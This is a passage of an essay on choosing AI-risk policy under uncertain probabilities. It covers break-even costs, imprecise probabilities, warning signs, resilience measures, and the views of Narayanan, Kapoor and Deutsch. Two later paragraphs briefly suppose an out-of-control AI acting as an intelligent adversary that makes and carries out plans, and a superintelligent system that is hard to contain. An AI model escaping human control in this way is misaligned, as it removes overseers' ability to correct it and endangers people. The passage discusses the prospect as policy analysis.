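|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.05% | 400,000 more | 79.6 million more | Buy, under every rule |
| $40 billion | 1% | 7.2 million fewer | 72 million more | Depends on the rule |
| $500 billion | 12.5% | 99.2 million fewer | 20 million fewer | Reject, under every rule |

Every probability in the range leads to the same choice if the programme costs less than $4 billion or more than $400 billion. Between those prices, the analyst needs either a better estimate or a reason to prefer one of the decision rules.

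She may also be wrong about how well the programme works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it removes a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance that it backfires and adds a tenth. On average it removes only 2% of the risk, which raises the break-even point for the $40 billion programme from 1% to 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about whether a policy would lower or raise the risk can therefore matter as much as their doubts about the size of the risk.

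The value she places on the future can matter even more. If she thinks extinction would be a hundred times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent future generations from being born, the break-even point falls to 0.01%. That is below her whole range, so she should buy the programme under every rule. But if she treats the loss as infinite, any probability above zero justifies any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this conclusion to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

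It can also be a mistake to judge programmes one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article discusses a pair of bets that the philosopher Adam Elga used to argue against imprecise probabilities. In one version, the first bet on a coin of unknown bias loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone who puts the probability of heads anywhere from 0% to 100% has no clear reason to accept either bet alone, yet taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may refuse both. Either way, a government would do well to consider a programme that is useful if AI proves dangerous together with one that is useful if it doesn't.

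### Deciding without a total

Some ways of choosing do not require anyone to state a probability of catastrophe. One is to rank the risks and deal with the largest first. Ranking is easier than measuring, but it still depends on judgements of relative likelihood, and the largest risk is not always the best place to spend money. Suppose a billion dollars would remove either a hundredth of a 5% risk or a fifth of a 0.5% risk. The first option reduces the total danger by 0.05 percentage points and the second by 0.1, so the smaller risk should come first. A ranking also can't show how much to spend altogether.

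Another way is to watch for warning signs and act when they appear. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI systems can carry out open-ended AI research, because many forecasts of explosive progress assume they will be able to. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the systems' papers. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting AI milestones, since these arrive often enough for forecasters to build a track record, but they insist that the milestones be well defined. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this as doing well in graduate examinations.

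Warning signs can settle a decision that the original range left open. The evidence in the earlier example raised the range from 0.1%–10% to 2%–69%, all of which is above the $40 billion programme's break-even point. But waiting for a sign may make the programme less effective. If it would remove only a hundredth of the risk by then, its break-even point would be 10%, which is inside the new range and leaves the decision open again. Somebody also has to decide in advance which signs count and how strong they must be, which means judging how much more likely each sign is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

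Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would be useful in nearly any future, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting accidents and building early warning systems. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials and AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids. Such measures can be worth buying even if the probability of extinction is zero. For example, a disease-monitoring network that costs $10 billion and prevents $12 billion of damage from ordinary epidemics pays for itself, before counting any protection it gives against a catastrophe.

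They admit that governments are bad at building resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by decree. Resilience may also not be enough, because it helps a society recover from a shock, and no society can recover from extinction. A government that thinks extinction at all likely will therefore also want measures to prevent it.

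Some policies also help in one future and do harm in another. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of letting anyone download powerful AI models. This spreads the means of defence widely if AI remains a tool under human control, but might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously pursue such policies for now and be ready to change course. That advice makes sense if they think the first future is much more likely, or expect to recognise the second in time. Either way, they are judging likelihood without giving a number.

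### Deutsch's advice

Deutsch would rather increase people's ability to solve problems in general. He told Walker that only rapid growth of knowledge will save civilisation, and that fundamental knowledge is the most valuable kind because it is more likely than research on a particular threat to protect people from dangers they don't yet know about. He wants more fundamental science, and would like senior scientists to be able to fund young researchers with promising ideas without going through committees. He also thinks people are doing too little to prepare for engineered pandemics, and that they should at least learn how to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships in case an asteroid approaches from an unexpected direction.

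This advice offers some protection against hazards that a list of hazards would miss. It also helps even if no catastrophe occurs, because the same knowledge makes people healthier and richer, and a richer society can afford more protection.

But fundamental knowledge can create dangers too, as the discovery of nuclear fission did. Carl Sagan opposed developing the technology to deflect asteroids because somebody could use it to steer one towards the Earth. Deutsch thinks that Sagan was wrong, and that people working on defences will have the advantage if nobody holds them back.

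AI is a harder case for Deutsch. *Wizards and prophets of AI*, a draft essay on the dispute between optimists and pessimists, points out that an out-of-control AI, unlike a plague or an asteroid, would be an intelligent adversary that could make and carry out plans. The more confident someone is that people can overcome any obstacle, the more they should perhaps worry about a machine with the same ability. Deutsch can answer that AGI is not imminent, but he would then be making a forecast.

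Deutsch's advice also depends on the size of the existing risk. Suppose that faster research would remove a fifth of that risk but add half a percentage point through new inventions. Faster research would then make civilisation safer only if the existing risk were above 2.5%. Deutsch would reject the two assumed figures as prophecy, but his advice still depends on faster research removing more risk than it adds.
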